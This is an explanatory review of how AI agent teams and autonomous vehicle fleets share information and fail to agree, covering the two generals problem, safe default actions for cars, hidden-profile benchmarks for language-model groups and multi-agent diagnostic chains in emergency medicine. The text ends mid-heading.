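# Coordination between AI agents in medicine and autonomous fleets: how information sharing fails and how safety is assured

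## How groups of AI agents share information, and why messages alone cannot guarantee agreement

A multi-agent system is one whose result depends on several agents that exchange information or affect one another. An agent here is a program, vehicle or person that receives information, decides and acts within a larger system. Hospitals are starting to use teams of language models (AI programs that read and write text) to work through a diagnosis, each with its own part of the case. Operators of robotaxis and delivery drones run fleets whose members have to maneuver around one another. The people who answer a machine's questions are also agents, such as a physician who confirms a finding or a remote employee who suggests a way around roadworks when a robotaxi gets stuck.

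Usually no single agent sees the whole situation. Information asymmetry means that agents hold different relevant facts, whether or not they know it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) observed in *Autonomous Agents for Collaborative Task Under Information Asymmetry* that teams of language models had been built on the assumption that information is shared, which fails once each agent serves a different person and can read only that person's files. In their own system, agents ask one another for missing information. In a network of 140 people and 588 relationships, the agents searched nearly 70,000 messages and finished tasks in under three minutes. Agents can therefore get facts from each other quickly and on a fair scale, but getting the right fact to the right agent every time is harder and depends first on which agents talk to each other.

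### Who talks to whom

Suppose a team of AI agents assesses a patient with chest pain in an emergency department. The agents might discuss the case, with each one reading the notes, posting an opinion, then reading the others' opinions and revising its own until the group agrees or votes. Discussion risks false consensus, where agents agree because of repetition, deference or vote counting rather than independent checks of the evidence.

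The hospital might instead use an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to other agents and combines their results. It sends the heart tracing to a cardiology agent and the chest scan to a radiology agent. Neither specialist sees the other's material, so only the orchestrator's summary brings the two sets of findings together. Or the hospital might use a chain of hand-offs, in which each agent passes the case and the information about it to the next. An intake agent questions the patient, a second agent orders tests, and a third proposes a diagnosis. If the intake agent leaves out that the patient takes a blood thinner, the later agents have no reason to look for it.

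Suppose a robotaxi comes upon a street that a fire crew has half closed. The car sends a question to a control centre, where a person answers it or suggests a path. Meanwhile, the car's automated driving system, the hardware and software that drive it without a human driver, keeps driving. This service is called remote assistance, and one centre serves many cars.

Cars can also coordinate directly over V2X, radio communication between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment or networks. *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025) simulates a lane change in which a car that wants to move over broadcasts a request every 100 milliseconds to the car blocking it. If no answer comes within one second, the first car drops the attempt. If the other car agrees, it slows at 2 metres per second squared for one second and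 then holds its speed, while the first car moves in and keeps sending confirmations.

These arrangements can be combined. Cars at a crossing without signals can elect one car to act as a traffic light for the rest, making it a temporary orchestrator. *Unconventional Arterial Intersection Designs under Connected and Automated Vehicle Environment* (2018), a survey, calls the election a major barrier to using the scheme, because the cars must end up with exactly one leader, and lost messages can leave them disagreeing about which car that is. Cars that appoint a coordinator therefore still have to reach agreement, first on who the coordinator is. Other vehicles exchange no messages at all. *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) classes this as emergent coordination, in which each vehicle assumes that the others are rational, guesses what they will do and plans around the guess.

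### Five ways to lose a fact

A fact that would have changed a decision can drop out at several points, and the repair depends on which.

The information an agent needs may never have been observed, as when nobody asked a patient about blood thinners. Similarly, a car's sensors can measure the speed of the car alongside, but not what its driver or software intends to do. The lane-change simulations give an idea of how much this matters. On a virtual six-lane highway with 15 vehicles per kilometre and lane, 57% of coordinated lane changes succeeded when cars assumed that their neighbours would hold their speed, and 85% when cars had their neighbours' plans. At 25 vehicles, the figures were 41% and 79%. Lost messages played almost no part, since nearly every negotiation went through. The failures came afterwards, when traffic did something the cars had not predicted. The comparison somewhat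 overstates the benefit of shared plans, because Molina-Masegosa and colleagues computed the neighbours' future paths with the simulator's own rules of movement, up to 500 metres ahead, which is better information than a real broadcast would carry. Most of the failures that remained with shared plans began with events beyond the 500 metres.

An agent may have a fact that another agent needs but never send it, often because it cannot tell that the other agent needs it. Experimenters recreate this problem with a task called a hidden profile, in which the facts known to everyone favour a wrong option and the group must combine facts held by separate members to find the right one.

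An agent may send correct information too late for it to be useful, as when a potassium result arrives after the injection. The crossing procedure in *Distributed Algorithm for Collision Avoidance at Road Intersections* (2017) discards any message that misses its time slot as outdated. A message that the radio never delivers is the extreme case of lateness, and the receiver cannot tell a late message from a lost one until the late one arrives.

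A message may already be wrong when it is sent. A summary may turn "Allergies: not asked" into "no allergies", or a car with a faulty sensor may broadcast a position that is three metres off. Sometimes the error is deliberate. Casimiro, Ekenstedt and Schiller (2019) warn in *Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems* that malicious drivers can exploit a system in which cars act on one another's declared intentions.

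A fact can also arrive correct and on time but have no effect on the decision, as when the radiology agent's note is in the file but the orchestrator goes with the majority. Better networks don't fix this problem, nor do they help when no agent observed the fact. These failures are hard to diagnose because an agent that receives no message cannot tell whether there was nothing to report, another agent withheld the information, or a message is still on its way.

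### A decision problem with divided observations

The standard formal model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable decision problem (in the literature, a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or DEC-POMDP). Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define it for m agents by these parts:

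- a set of states s, each a full description of the situation, which the agents may be unable to see;
- for each agent i, a set of actions aᵢ;
- the probability P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₘ) that the situation moves from s to s′ when the agents take those actions together;
- for each agent i, a private observation oᵢ, with a probability O(o₁, …, oₘ | a₁, …, aₘ, s′) for every combination of observations;
- one reward R(s, a₁, …, aₘ), a single number for the whole team.

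Each agent follows a policy, a rule that turns its own history of observations oᵢ(1), …, oᵢ(t) into its next action. The task is to choose the m policies together, in advance, to maximize the expected sum of rewards over T steps. Each agent then carries out its policy separately. In this model, a message is an action by the sender that changes what the receiver observes.

The agents here share the same goal, so none has a reason to deceive the others. But the reward depends on all their actions together, while each agent chooses its action using only what it has observed. Suppose patients with weak kidneys need half the usual dose of a drug. One agent writes the prescription, which shows only a number of milligrams, and another checks it. The patient gets the full dose if each agent leaves the correction to the other, and a quarter of it if both make the correction. Both agents may have the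 kidney result, but neither can tell whether the other has already adjusted for it. To choose well, an agent has to reason about what information the other has, and about what information the other assumes it has.

This regress makes planning harder. A single agent with a partial view can summarize its whole history as one estimate of how likely each state is, and plan from that. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes that a team generally has no such single estimate. A computer can find the best policy for one agent with a full view in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Bernstein and his co-authors proved that for two or more agents with partial views, the problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time. This rules out any polynomial-time method and probably means doubly exponential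 time in the worst case.

The proof uses a tiling puzzle. Two agents who cannot talk each see one randomly chosen square of an enormous grid and name a tile for it. The team loses a point if the two tiles could not both belong to one consistent pattern. The agents can be sure of never losing a point only if they have agreed on a pattern for the entire grid beforehand. The result concerns the worst case, and many real crossings and clinics are easier. But it explains why designers of working systems rely on simple rules fixed in advance and seldom compute an optimal joint plan.

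Messages between agents take time, and some do not arrive. If every agent could instead share every observation instantly and without using any resources, the team would in effect be a single agent that sees everything its members see.

### The two generals

Computer scientists showed in the 1970s that two agents cannot guarantee agreement by exchanging messages over a channel that may lose them. E. A. Akkoyunlu, K. Ekanadham and R. V. Huber published the argument in 1975, using two groups of gangsters as the example. Jim Gray retold it in 1978 with two generals, and his version became the standard one. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, gave the analysis that most later work builds on.

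Two divisions of an army are camped on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win only if they attack together, and the generals can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends the message "attack at dawn", but he cannot act on it because he does not know whether General B received it. B sends back an acknowledgement, but then B does not know whether it arrived. A can acknowledge the acknowledgement, but the same problem recurs with each new message. Even if the messenger gets through every time, the generals still cannot be certain that they will attack together.

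The proof assumes that each general follows fixed rules, that neither attacks if no message arrives, and that the rules guarantee a joint attack or none. Suppose an attack is possible, and consider a night that ends in one with the fewest delivered messages. The sender of the last delivered message never learns whether it arrived, so he would attack even if it were lost. The other general would then have to attack too, since the rules rule out a lone attack. But that attack would take place with one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the choice of night. Therefore, under any rules that guarantee a joint attack or none, neither general ever attacks.

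Halpern and Moses attributed the failure to a lack of common knowledge. A fact φ is common knowledge when everyone in the group knows φ (written Eφ), everyone knows that everyone knows it (E²φ), and so on without end. The weakest state on their scale is distributed knowledge, where someone who pooled what all the members know would know φ, even if no member does. A medical team has distributed knowledge of a diagnosis when its specialists each hold one piece of it. A guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack, and each delivered message adds at most one level of "everyone knows". Halpern and Moses proved that if messages may be lost, sending them cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so in complete silence. Two generals with good clocks can have common knowledge that it is five o'clock, but no finite exchange over such a channel gives them common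 knowledge of a new plan.

Even when every message is sure to arrive, uncertainty about its arrival time can prevent agents from reaching common knowledge. Suppose a message arrives either immediately or after a delay ε, and the sender cannot tell which. Each further level of "A knows that B knows" then takes another ε, and there are infinitely many levels. A shared clock and a time stamp on the message solve this problem, because ε after the stamped time, both agents know that the message has arrived and that the other knows it. This solution does not work if messages can be lost.

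The theorem rules out certainty, but sending extra copies of a message can make disagreement unlikely. Suppose A sends n copies and attacks whether or not they arrive, while B attacks if it receives any copy. If each copy independently has a 5% chance of being lost, A attacks alone with probability 0.05ⁿ, which is one in 8,000 for three copies. This calculation depends heavily on the losses being independent, but radio losses come in bursts, and a truck that blocks one message tends to block the next.

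Even when an adversary chooses which messages are lost, a randomised procedure can limit the risk that two parties disagree. George Varghese and Nancy Lynch found one that works if the adversary knows the procedure but not its random choices, and Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) re-examined it in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*. One party draws a secret number, the key, between 1 and the number of message rounds, R, and attaches it to its messages. Each party counts how many levels of "everyone knows" it has reached, and attacks only if its count has reached the key. The two counts never differ by more than one, so only one value of the key can make the parties disagree, and the probability of disagreement is at most 1/R. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved that no procedure does better. At one round every 100 milliseconds, reducing the worst-case risk to 1% takes 100 rounds, or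 ten seconds, which is far too long for two cars at a junction.

Messages between programs on a hospital's own network are seldom lost, so the two generals theorem applies less directly there. But an agent that gets no sign of whether anyone took its note into account is in much the same position as a general who can't tell whether his message arrived.

### Two cars and a lost message

Since agents cannot be certain that they agree, a designer has to decide what each one does when it receives no message. Suppose cars A and B approach a narrow passage from opposite ends. A radios that it will go first. If B receives the message, it gives way and sends an acknowledgement. Each message has a 5% chance of being lost, independently of the other.

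In the careless version B drives on when it hears nothing, and A does not wait for a reply. Whenever A's message goes missing, both cars enter, so they conflict 5% of the time. In the careful version B yields by default and A stays put until the acknowledgement comes. A then sets off only if both messages arrive, which happens with probability 0.95² = 0.9025. In the other 9.75% of cases A has to wait, and no collision follows. The two remaining combinations complete the picture:

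| A, without a reply | B, without a message | The cars conflict | A has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| drives | drives | 5% | never |
| waits | drives | never | 9.75% |
| drives | yields | never | never |
| waits | yields | never | 9.75% |

A conflict can occur only if both cars go by default, so the default action determines whether a lost message causes danger or delay. In the third row, B gives way every time, even when no car is coming, so the message has no effect. This rule also fails if B is an older car that doesn't know it, in which case A must wait to prevent a crash. Delay is also easier to reduce than danger. If A may ask three times and losses stay independent, the chance that all three exchanges fail is 0.0975³, just under one in a thousand.

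Real procedures use defaults like these. In *When Cooperation Should End* (2026), two cars that fail to complete a request, a response and a confirmation in the allowed time both go back to only announcing their plans. In *AutoMCM* (2021), if the cars' regular status messages stop arriving for a certain period, both cars treat it as a communication error and return to driving on their own.

Morales-Ponce, Schiller and Falcone (2014), in *Cooperation with Disagreement Correction in the Presence of Communication Failures*, accept the impossibility result and limit how long disagreement can last instead of guaranteeing agreement. Their example is a platoon, a line of cars that use radio to follow each other closely. In every round, each car must hear from all the others. A car that misses a message switches to a default setting, ordinary cruise control that needs no radio, and announces the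 switch in the next round. The other cars then switch whether they receive the announcement or miss it, because missing any message triggers the switch. The cars can therefore disagree for one round at most. Shortening the rounds reduces the time they can disagree but makes them fall back to cruise control more often.

A timer can be unsafe if agents assume that a task is finished when the time runs out. Casimiro, Ekenstedt and Schiller describe an earlier crossing procedure in which a car's permission to enter a junction expired after a set time. If the car had stopped in the middle, the next car would still get permission, and only some other safety system could prevent a crash. Their revision keeps the permission active until the car reports that it has left, so the junction counts as occupied if no report arrives. A lost report could then block the junction permanently, so waiting cars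 also use position data to work out whether it is clear.

Alpturer, Halpern and van der Meyden (2024), in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols*, require a crossing procedure to guarantee both safety, meaning no collisions, and liveness, meaning that every vehicle eventually gets through. Safety alone is not enough, because a procedure could prevent collisions by making every vehicle wait forever. They prove that procedures can have both properties even when some cars' transmitters fail. This does not contradict the generals problem, because cars at a crossing never need to act at the same moment, only to avoid doing so. The formal model also assumes that every receiver works, so the cars at the front of their lanes all hear the same broadcasts.

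Safe defaults are harder to choose in medicine. A prescribing agent that finds no kidney result can assume healthy kidneys or hold the drug until the result comes, but a patient with a serious infection may get worse during the wait. A car can wait harmlessly at a stop line, but may block an ambulance if it stops across a junction. The minimal risk condition is the stable stopped state that a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Runtime assurance is monitoring during operation that replaces an unsafe action with a safer one, for instance by holding A back when no acknowledgement has come. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For cars that negotiate by radio, the argument has to cover what each car does when it loses radio contact.

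## Tests in which each agent holds part of the facts

Groups of language-model agents often choose the wrong option when each agent holds different facts, because the decisive facts never come up in the conversation. This happens even though the agents all want the same outcome and, unlike the two generals, receive every message in a shared chat. Researchers measure this failure with an experimental design that psychologists developed for human committees.

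### The hidden-profile design

The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden profile test in 1985. The experimenter writes facts about several options, gives every member of a group the facts that favour a worse option, and divides the remaining facts among them. The members then discuss the options and choose one. If they follow their first impressions, they will agree on the wrong option, probably quickly, because they all started from the same misleading facts.

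Human groups do poorly when each member holds part of the facts. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, summarize a 2012 meta-analysis that found that such groups spent much more of their discussion on shared facts than on private ones, and reached the right answer less often than groups whose members all had full information. Arithmetic accounts for part of this. Suppose each of four people mentions any given fact they know with probability 0.3. A fact that all four know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, while a fact that only one of them knows comes up 30% of the time. If each person holds one private fact, the chance that all four facts come up is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. Even if people mention 90% of what they know, all four come up only 66% of the time. People also tend to repeat facts that others can confirm, which widens the difference between shared and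 private facts.

In Halpern and Moses's terms, the group has distributed knowledge of the right answer from the start. The test measures whether the agents can settle on that answer through conversation.

### An evacuation with eleven facts

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for language models. In one task, four agents must decide where to evacuate a village. The options are West City, across a bridge; East Town, beyond a tunnel; and North Hill, which has a driveway and walking trails leading to it.

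All four agents know seven facts. Three describe the routes. The others are that West City has hotels ready with supplies, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, that the school on North Hill is usable but lacks privacy, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. On these facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice. Each agent also has one fact that no other agent has:

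| Agent | Private fact |
|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the level of the bridge. |
| 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water. |
| 3 | The supply truck was heading for the tunnel. |
| 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck. |

Agent 1's fact alone suggests that the bridge is still passable. Combined with agent 2's fact, it means that the bridge is about to flood, which rules out West City. Agent 3's fact seems harmless, and agent 4 knows of a fire but not its location. Together, their facts place the fire at the tunnel, which rules out East Town. That leaves North Hill, which the villagers can reach by the driveway because the mudslide covers only the trails.

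The group needs all four private facts. If agent 4 never mentions the fire, the group can rule out West City but will send the villagers to East Town, towards the fire. A group that shares most of what it knows can therefore do as badly as one that shares nothing.

Li and colleagues measure accuracy as the share of agents that choose the right option, and they compare three scores. Agents that each hold part of the facts vote before and after a discussion. Other agents receive all the facts and vote without discussion. The difference between the score of the fully informed agents and the score after discussion measures how much accuracy a group loses because its members start with different facts.

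### How Li and colleagues made the tasks

Li and colleagues designed three tasks by hand, including the evacuation, and adapted five from earlier experiments with people. For the rest, they asked GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, to write 200 candidates. Their instructions required each task to have at least three options, shared facts that pointed to a particular wrong option, and one private fact per participant. The wrong option still had to look best to anyone who knew the shared facts and only one private fact. The private facts together had to prove the right answer, and removing any one of them had to leave it uncertain.

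GPT-4.1 agents then tried each candidate task without discussion, in ten sessions with all the facts and ten with the facts split among them. Li and colleagues kept a task if accuracy was at least 80% with all the facts and at most 20% with the facts split. Of the 200 candidates, 57 passed.

Tasks that pass these filters can be solved by one agent with full information and are rarely solved by an agent working alone with partial information. The filters do not check that every private fact is necessary, which depends on whether GPT-4.1 followed its instructions. Some generated tasks may therefore be easier to solve with facts missing than the evacuation task is. Because GPT-4.1 was the filter, the tasks also suit its way of reasoning, and other models may find them harder or easier for reasons unrelated to teamwork.

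### What 15 models scored

The main experiment covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, with ten sessions per task. Before discussion, no model with split facts chose correctly more than 21.7% of the time, because the shared facts were misleading. After discussion, the average rose to 30.1%. This is about the level of random guessing, which would score up to a third on the generated tasks because they have at least three options. Single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time.

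The models differed widely. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, scoring 67.1% after discussion, compared with 98.1% when one agent had all the facts. The smaller Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite scored 55.0% and 39.4% after discussion. GPT-5-Nano did not improve with discussion. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 percentage points lower after discussion than it did with full information, the largest drop of any model. Groups of larger models, or of models that reasoned better individually, did not reliably do better, so a hospital cannot infer from a model's examination scores how well several copies of it will pool a patient's findings.

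Li and colleagues also gave the three tasks they had designed by hand to 96 people, recruited online and put in groups of four. Participants chatted for 15 minutes and earned a dollar for a right answer, plus another if the whole group was right. The table compares their results with those of GPT-4.1 on the same tasks.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
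| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 was better than people at reasoning from the full set of facts, but people gained more from discussion. Discussion closed 54% of the gap between the first and last columns for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. Three tasks are too few to show whether people are generally better at pooling facts, but they show that pooling is hard for both.

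### Changing the discussion

To find out where the groups go wrong, Li and colleagues varied the discussion on those same three tasks, again with GPT-4.1.

| Change to the discussion | Accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|
| None (15 rounds) | 23.3% |
| 5 rounds | 10.8% |
| 10 rounds | 20.0% |
| 20 rounds | 13.3% |
| Telling agents to reason step by step | 22.2% |
| Telling agents that their information differs | 36.7% |
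| Telling agents to share all their information | 46.7% |
| Telling one of the four agents to dissent | 49.2% |
| Adding an agent that summarizes the discussion each round | 10.0% |
| Making every agent disclose all its facts in the first round | 96.7% |

Longer discussion helped up to about 15 rounds, but accuracy dropped at 20. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra rounds reinforce a wrong consensus, though the standard errors are large enough that the drop could be partly chance. Accuracy stayed between 20% and 24% when agents were prompted to be cooperative. When all of them were prompted to be confrontational, no group reached a correct majority.

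A single dissenter doubled accuracy, but hidden-profile tasks favor dissent because the obvious option is always wrong. When all four agents were told to dissent, they scored 37.5% after discussion, but they had already scored about 34% before it, presumably because contrary agents vote against the obvious option. In a clinic the obvious diagnosis is usually right, and a dissenting agent would sometimes talk the group out of it. HiddenBench can't measure that harm because it has no tasks in which the obvious option is right.

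Larger groups seemed to do worse. Accuracy was 51.4% with three agents, 32.1% with four and 2.3% with seven, although groups of six did better than groups of five. But groups of different sizes worked on different tasks, and Li and colleagues had only five tasks for each size above four. According to *Proxifield* (2026), which reuses the extended set of tasks, each task has as many agents as private facts, so a bigger group also has more facts to bring out. If each private fact came up 80% of the time, independently of the others, three agents would bring out all of theirs in 51% of discussions and seven agents in only 21%. The measured fall is steeper, but five tasks per size are too few to tell whether the extra loss comes from the size of the group or from the tasks themselves.

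### Do agents fail to share facts or fail to use them?

Forced disclosure had by far the largest effect, raising accuracy to 96.7%, compared with 73.3% for single agents given all the facts without discussion. GPT-4.1 agents can therefore combine the facts once they have them. Adding a summarizing agent did not help, because it could only repeat what the others had already said. This result suggests that forgetting is not the problem.

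Li and colleagues conclude that agents do not reason about what others might know but have not yet said. Their transcripts support this. Agents running the better models said when a point was new to them and asked for missing facts, while agents running weaker models reached a false consensus by endorsing the first proposal before anyone had shared a private fact.

The format of the test may also have contributed. Each agent received its facts in random order, with nothing to mark which one was private, and did not know that the others had different information. The instructions also limited each message to one or two sentences, so an agent in the evacuation task had eight facts and room for two or three. Telling agents to share everything raised accuracy only to 46.7%, half of what forced disclosure achieved, and the length limit may explain some of that difference.

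A simpler experiment removes both obstacles. In *AsymPuzl*, Cadet, Koh and Chin (2026) gave two agents, Alice and Bob, different views of a row of coloured shapes. Alice knew each shape's position but not its colour, while Bob knew its colour but not its position. They exchanged messages of any length until both had the complete row or they ran out of turns. Alice could see that the colours were missing, so she knew what to ask for.

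Under these conditions GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.0 solved nearly every puzzle. With 20 shapes, GPT-5 finished within two turns in 29 of 30 trials by sending its entire view at the start. GPT-5 had done badly on HiddenBench, though with its reasoning set to a minimum. The comparison suggests that strong models share facts readily when they can see that something is missing and have room to say what they know. HiddenBench tests the harder case, in which an agent has no sign that anything is missing. A doctor who sees "potassium: pending" will wait for the result or chase it, but nothing in the file would prompt the doctor to ask about a drug that no one recorded.

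Sending everything stops working when there is more material or some of it is irrelevant. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B solved every five-piece puzzle but none with 20 pieces. On larger puzzles it sent and requested a few pieces at a time, and errors accumulated over the exchanges. When Cadet and colleagues added ten irrelevant shapes to Alice's view of a five-piece puzzle, Claude 3.5's success rate fell from 100% to 3.3%, because it usually treated all its clues as correct. GPT-5 still solved every puzzle, typically by prompting Bob to mark any shape that did not belong. The workshop version of *AsymPuzl* also reports that weaker models often ignored their partner's messages or changed their own answers too much in response.

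More feedback could also lower the solve rate. Llama 3.3 70B solved every five-piece puzzle when it was told which positions in its own answer were wrong, but only 43.3% when it was also told which positions in its partner's answer were wrong. Cadet and colleagues suspect that agents tried to correct errors in an answer they could not see.

*Silo-Bench* (2026) appears to contradict Li and colleagues more directly. In 1,620 experiments, its agents communicated actively and organized themselves in ways that suited the task, but they consistently failed to combine the information they had gathered. On the most complex tasks, the overhead of coordination cancelled out the gains from working in parallel, and agents that spontaneously took the lead made results worse by becoming bottlenecks.

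The two findings are compatible if the difficulty depends on how much work remains after the agents have shared their facts. The evacuation has eleven short facts, and any agent that sees them all can rule out two destinations. When agents have to compute a result from many pieces, they still have much of the work to do after receiving them. *Silo-Bench* calls for ways to detect when a group has enough information, and for explicit procedures for agreeing on an answer.

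Experiments on sorting a list suggest what those procedures must cover. In *When 20 Agents Fail to Sort* (2026), success fell sharply as the number of agents grew. The agents lost track of their common state, followed different conventions, or disagreed about when they had finished. For example, if one agent numbered positions from zero and another from one, each would report a result that was correct by its own convention but did not fit the other's. Success improved substantially when agents exchanged a description of the whole problem early on and verified the result before committing a single final answer. The improvement was largest when agents worked on a shared record.

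### Newer models and measured remedies

Newer models alone have not solved the problem. Babu and colleagues ran HiddenBench on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model that anyone can download. It solved 95.4% of the tasks when given all the facts, but groups in which each agent held only part of them solved 43.1% after a discussion in a fixed speaking order. Babu and colleagues scored the group's vote, while Li and colleagues scored individual agents, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro was well below Gemini-2.5-Pro's 67.1% on either measure.

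What helped was control over who speaks and for what purpose. In the system that Babu and colleagues built, every agent reports after each message how likely it considers each option. A controller, which never answers the question itself, uses these reports and the transcript to choose the next step:

- If the group is confident but recent messages have added little evidence, it asks the agent that disagrees most to challenge the leading answer.
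- If opinions diverge, it asks that agent to explain its view.
- If messages have become repetitive, it asks the agent that has spoken least for a relevant fact that no one has mentioned.
- Otherwise, it asks the agent that has spoken least for a few facts that distinguish the options.

With fixed rules of this kind, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved all 65 tasks. Across 12 models, the average share of tasks solved rose to 83%, from 26% with a fixed speaking order. Removing the request in the last rule lowered the average most. This fits the diagnosis of Li and colleagues, since quiet agents share their private facts when asked.

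Babu and colleagues also add a statistical check that tries out each possible step on a copy of the discussion and replaces poor choices. The check contributes little to accuracy, since the same 12 models average about 82% with the rules alone. Its mathematical guarantee concerns how a step scores on the controller's own measure of a good discussion, so a group can satisfy it and still choose the wrong option. An operator could not use the guarantee in a safety case as evidence that the group's answers are right.

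The gains were smaller on another set of tasks, in which agents plan a trip for several people. The best controller reached 67%, against 50% for discussion in a fixed order. Single agents with all the facts reached only 37%, so these tasks were hard even when agents didn't have to share information.

In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) changed the content of the messages instead. They ran four agents on HiddenBench with Qwen3.8-27B, a model from Alibaba, and counted the tokens (the units of text a model produces) that each arrangement used. The last column shows how many agents working alone would use the same number of tokens.

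| Arrangement | Accuracy | Cost in single agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents post messages on a common board | 36.9% | 8.6 |
| Agents debate for two rounds | 68.8% | 8.8 |
| Agents debate for three rounds, knowing that the facts are split | 84.1% | 11.1 |
| Every agent's facts go into a shared record, with comments | 88.1% | 7.9 |
| Agents forward only their private facts | 95.9% | 6.2 |

Forwarding facts was the most accurate arrangement in the table and used the fewest resources. Its accuracy was slightly above the 94.2% that He and colleagues measured for agents with full information at an equal budget. Debate does worse because agents mostly send conclusions drawn from partial facts. In the evacuation task, agent 1 might recommend West City because the bridge is clear. The others would then receive a recommendation when they needed the height of the river. Arguments can mislead even agents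 that have every fact. In the shared record, comments attached to the facts led some of these agents to the wrong answer.

This remedy requires the agents, or the software around them, to identify which facts the others lack. That is easy when only a radiology agent has access to the scan, and harder when several agents have read overlapping parts of a record. In the conference version of their paper, Li and colleagues describe a less demanding protocol in which each agent brings up new facts and challenges the group's leading guess. This protocol substantially narrowed the gap across model families.

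An orchestrator can also collect the facts. He and colleagues let each agent read only one message but allowed agents to transfer their reading rights. In about a third of the discussions, the Qwen3.8-27B agents gave one member enough rights to read every fact. Allowing transfers raised accuracy from 49.6% to 67.7%, and adding a round of planning beforehand raised it to 82.2%. When He and colleagues appointed the collector themselves, accuracy was 86.3% at roughly half the cost, because agents left to organize themselves used about two thirds of their tokens on coordination. Agents running on five other models hardly ever gave one member this role on their own. In *Silo-Bench*, by contrast, self-appointed leaders did harm. The difference probably comes from the tasks, since one agent can solve an evacuation problem once it has all the facts, but a large computation may overload it.

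Training can improve how agents share facts without anyone supplying the correct answers. He and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on messages from its own group discussions that passed an automatic check. The check compared answers with those that copies of the original model gave when they had all the facts. Over five rounds of training, group accuracy on 200 newly written tasks rose from 50.9% to 88.6%. A trained agent working alone still solved fewer than 18% of them, so most of the improvement came from pooling facts. The figures are somewhat optimistic because He and colleagues also used these tasks to choose between versions of the model during training.

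Neither He and colleagues nor Babu and colleagues tested the strongest closed models of 2026, which may ask for missing facts more readily. Their tasks also favor the remedies, because each private fact is true, relevant and one sentence long. He and colleagues did test a less tidy task, DocSweep, in which the answer is spread across a collection of documents. Every agent can open any of the documents, but none can read the whole collection. Agents that organized themselves opened many of the same documents and scored 20.0%. When three agents each read an assigned share and a fourth combined their findings, the score was 93.0%. A long patient record presents the same difficulty, because agents can all have access to it and still miss facts on pages that none of them opens.

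## Diagnostic systems that lose information between one agent and the next

The review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports that 45% of studies of clinical multi-agent systems use a chain of hand-offs, 36% use an orchestrator, and only 9% combine votes. In most of these systems, then, the agents don't hold a discussion.

### A chain built from the best parts

*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether choosing the best model for each step of a diagnosis produces the best system. The study used the records of 2,400 patients who came to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston with acute abdominal pain. Each patient had one of four conditions: appendicitis (957 cases), an inflamed gallbladder (648), an inflamed pancreas (538) or diverticulitis (257), an inflammation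 of pouches in the bowel wall.

The first agent reads the patient's history and requests physical examinations, laboratory tests and scans until it declares that it has enough information or reaches ten turns. A retrieval model returns only the results requested. The second agent labels each laboratory value as high, normal or low, and the third ranks the possible diagnoses. An orchestrator moves the case from step to step by fixed rules.

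To choose a model for each job, Bedi and colleagues had eight language models each do all three jobs alone on 1,190 of the cases. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored highest for gathering information, with 0.107 on a measure of how much an agent covers per test. GPT-4.1 labelled the most laboratory values correctly, 85.4%. Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash diagnosed the most cases correctly, 78.0%. Bedi and colleagues put these three models in a chain and tested it on another 1,190 cases, along with 25 other chains and the eight models working alone.

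The chain of winners diagnosed 67.7% of the patients correctly. It did worse than 23 of the 25 other chains and seven of the eight single models. The table compares it with the most accurate chain.

| | Chain of the best parts | Most accurate chain |
|---|---|---|
| Gathers information | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.0-Flash |
| Interprets laboratory values | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.0-Flash |
| Names the diagnosis | Gemini-2.0-Flash | GPT-4o |
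| Recommended kinds of test requested | 46% | 71% |
| Requests per patient | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| Gathering score (coverage per test) | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Laboratory values labelled correctly | 85.5% | 82.8% |
| Cases with invented test results | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Correct diagnoses | 67.7% | 77.4% |

The chain built from the best components scored highest on both component measures, but its diagnostic accuracy was almost ten percentage points below that of the most accurate chain. The most accurate chain was right in 174 cases where the other was wrong, while the reverse happened in only 58. Bedi and colleagues identified the most accurate chain after seeing the results, which probably overstates its accuracy slightly, but the low rank of the chain built from the best components doesn't depend on that choice.

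### Why the best parts diagnosed worse

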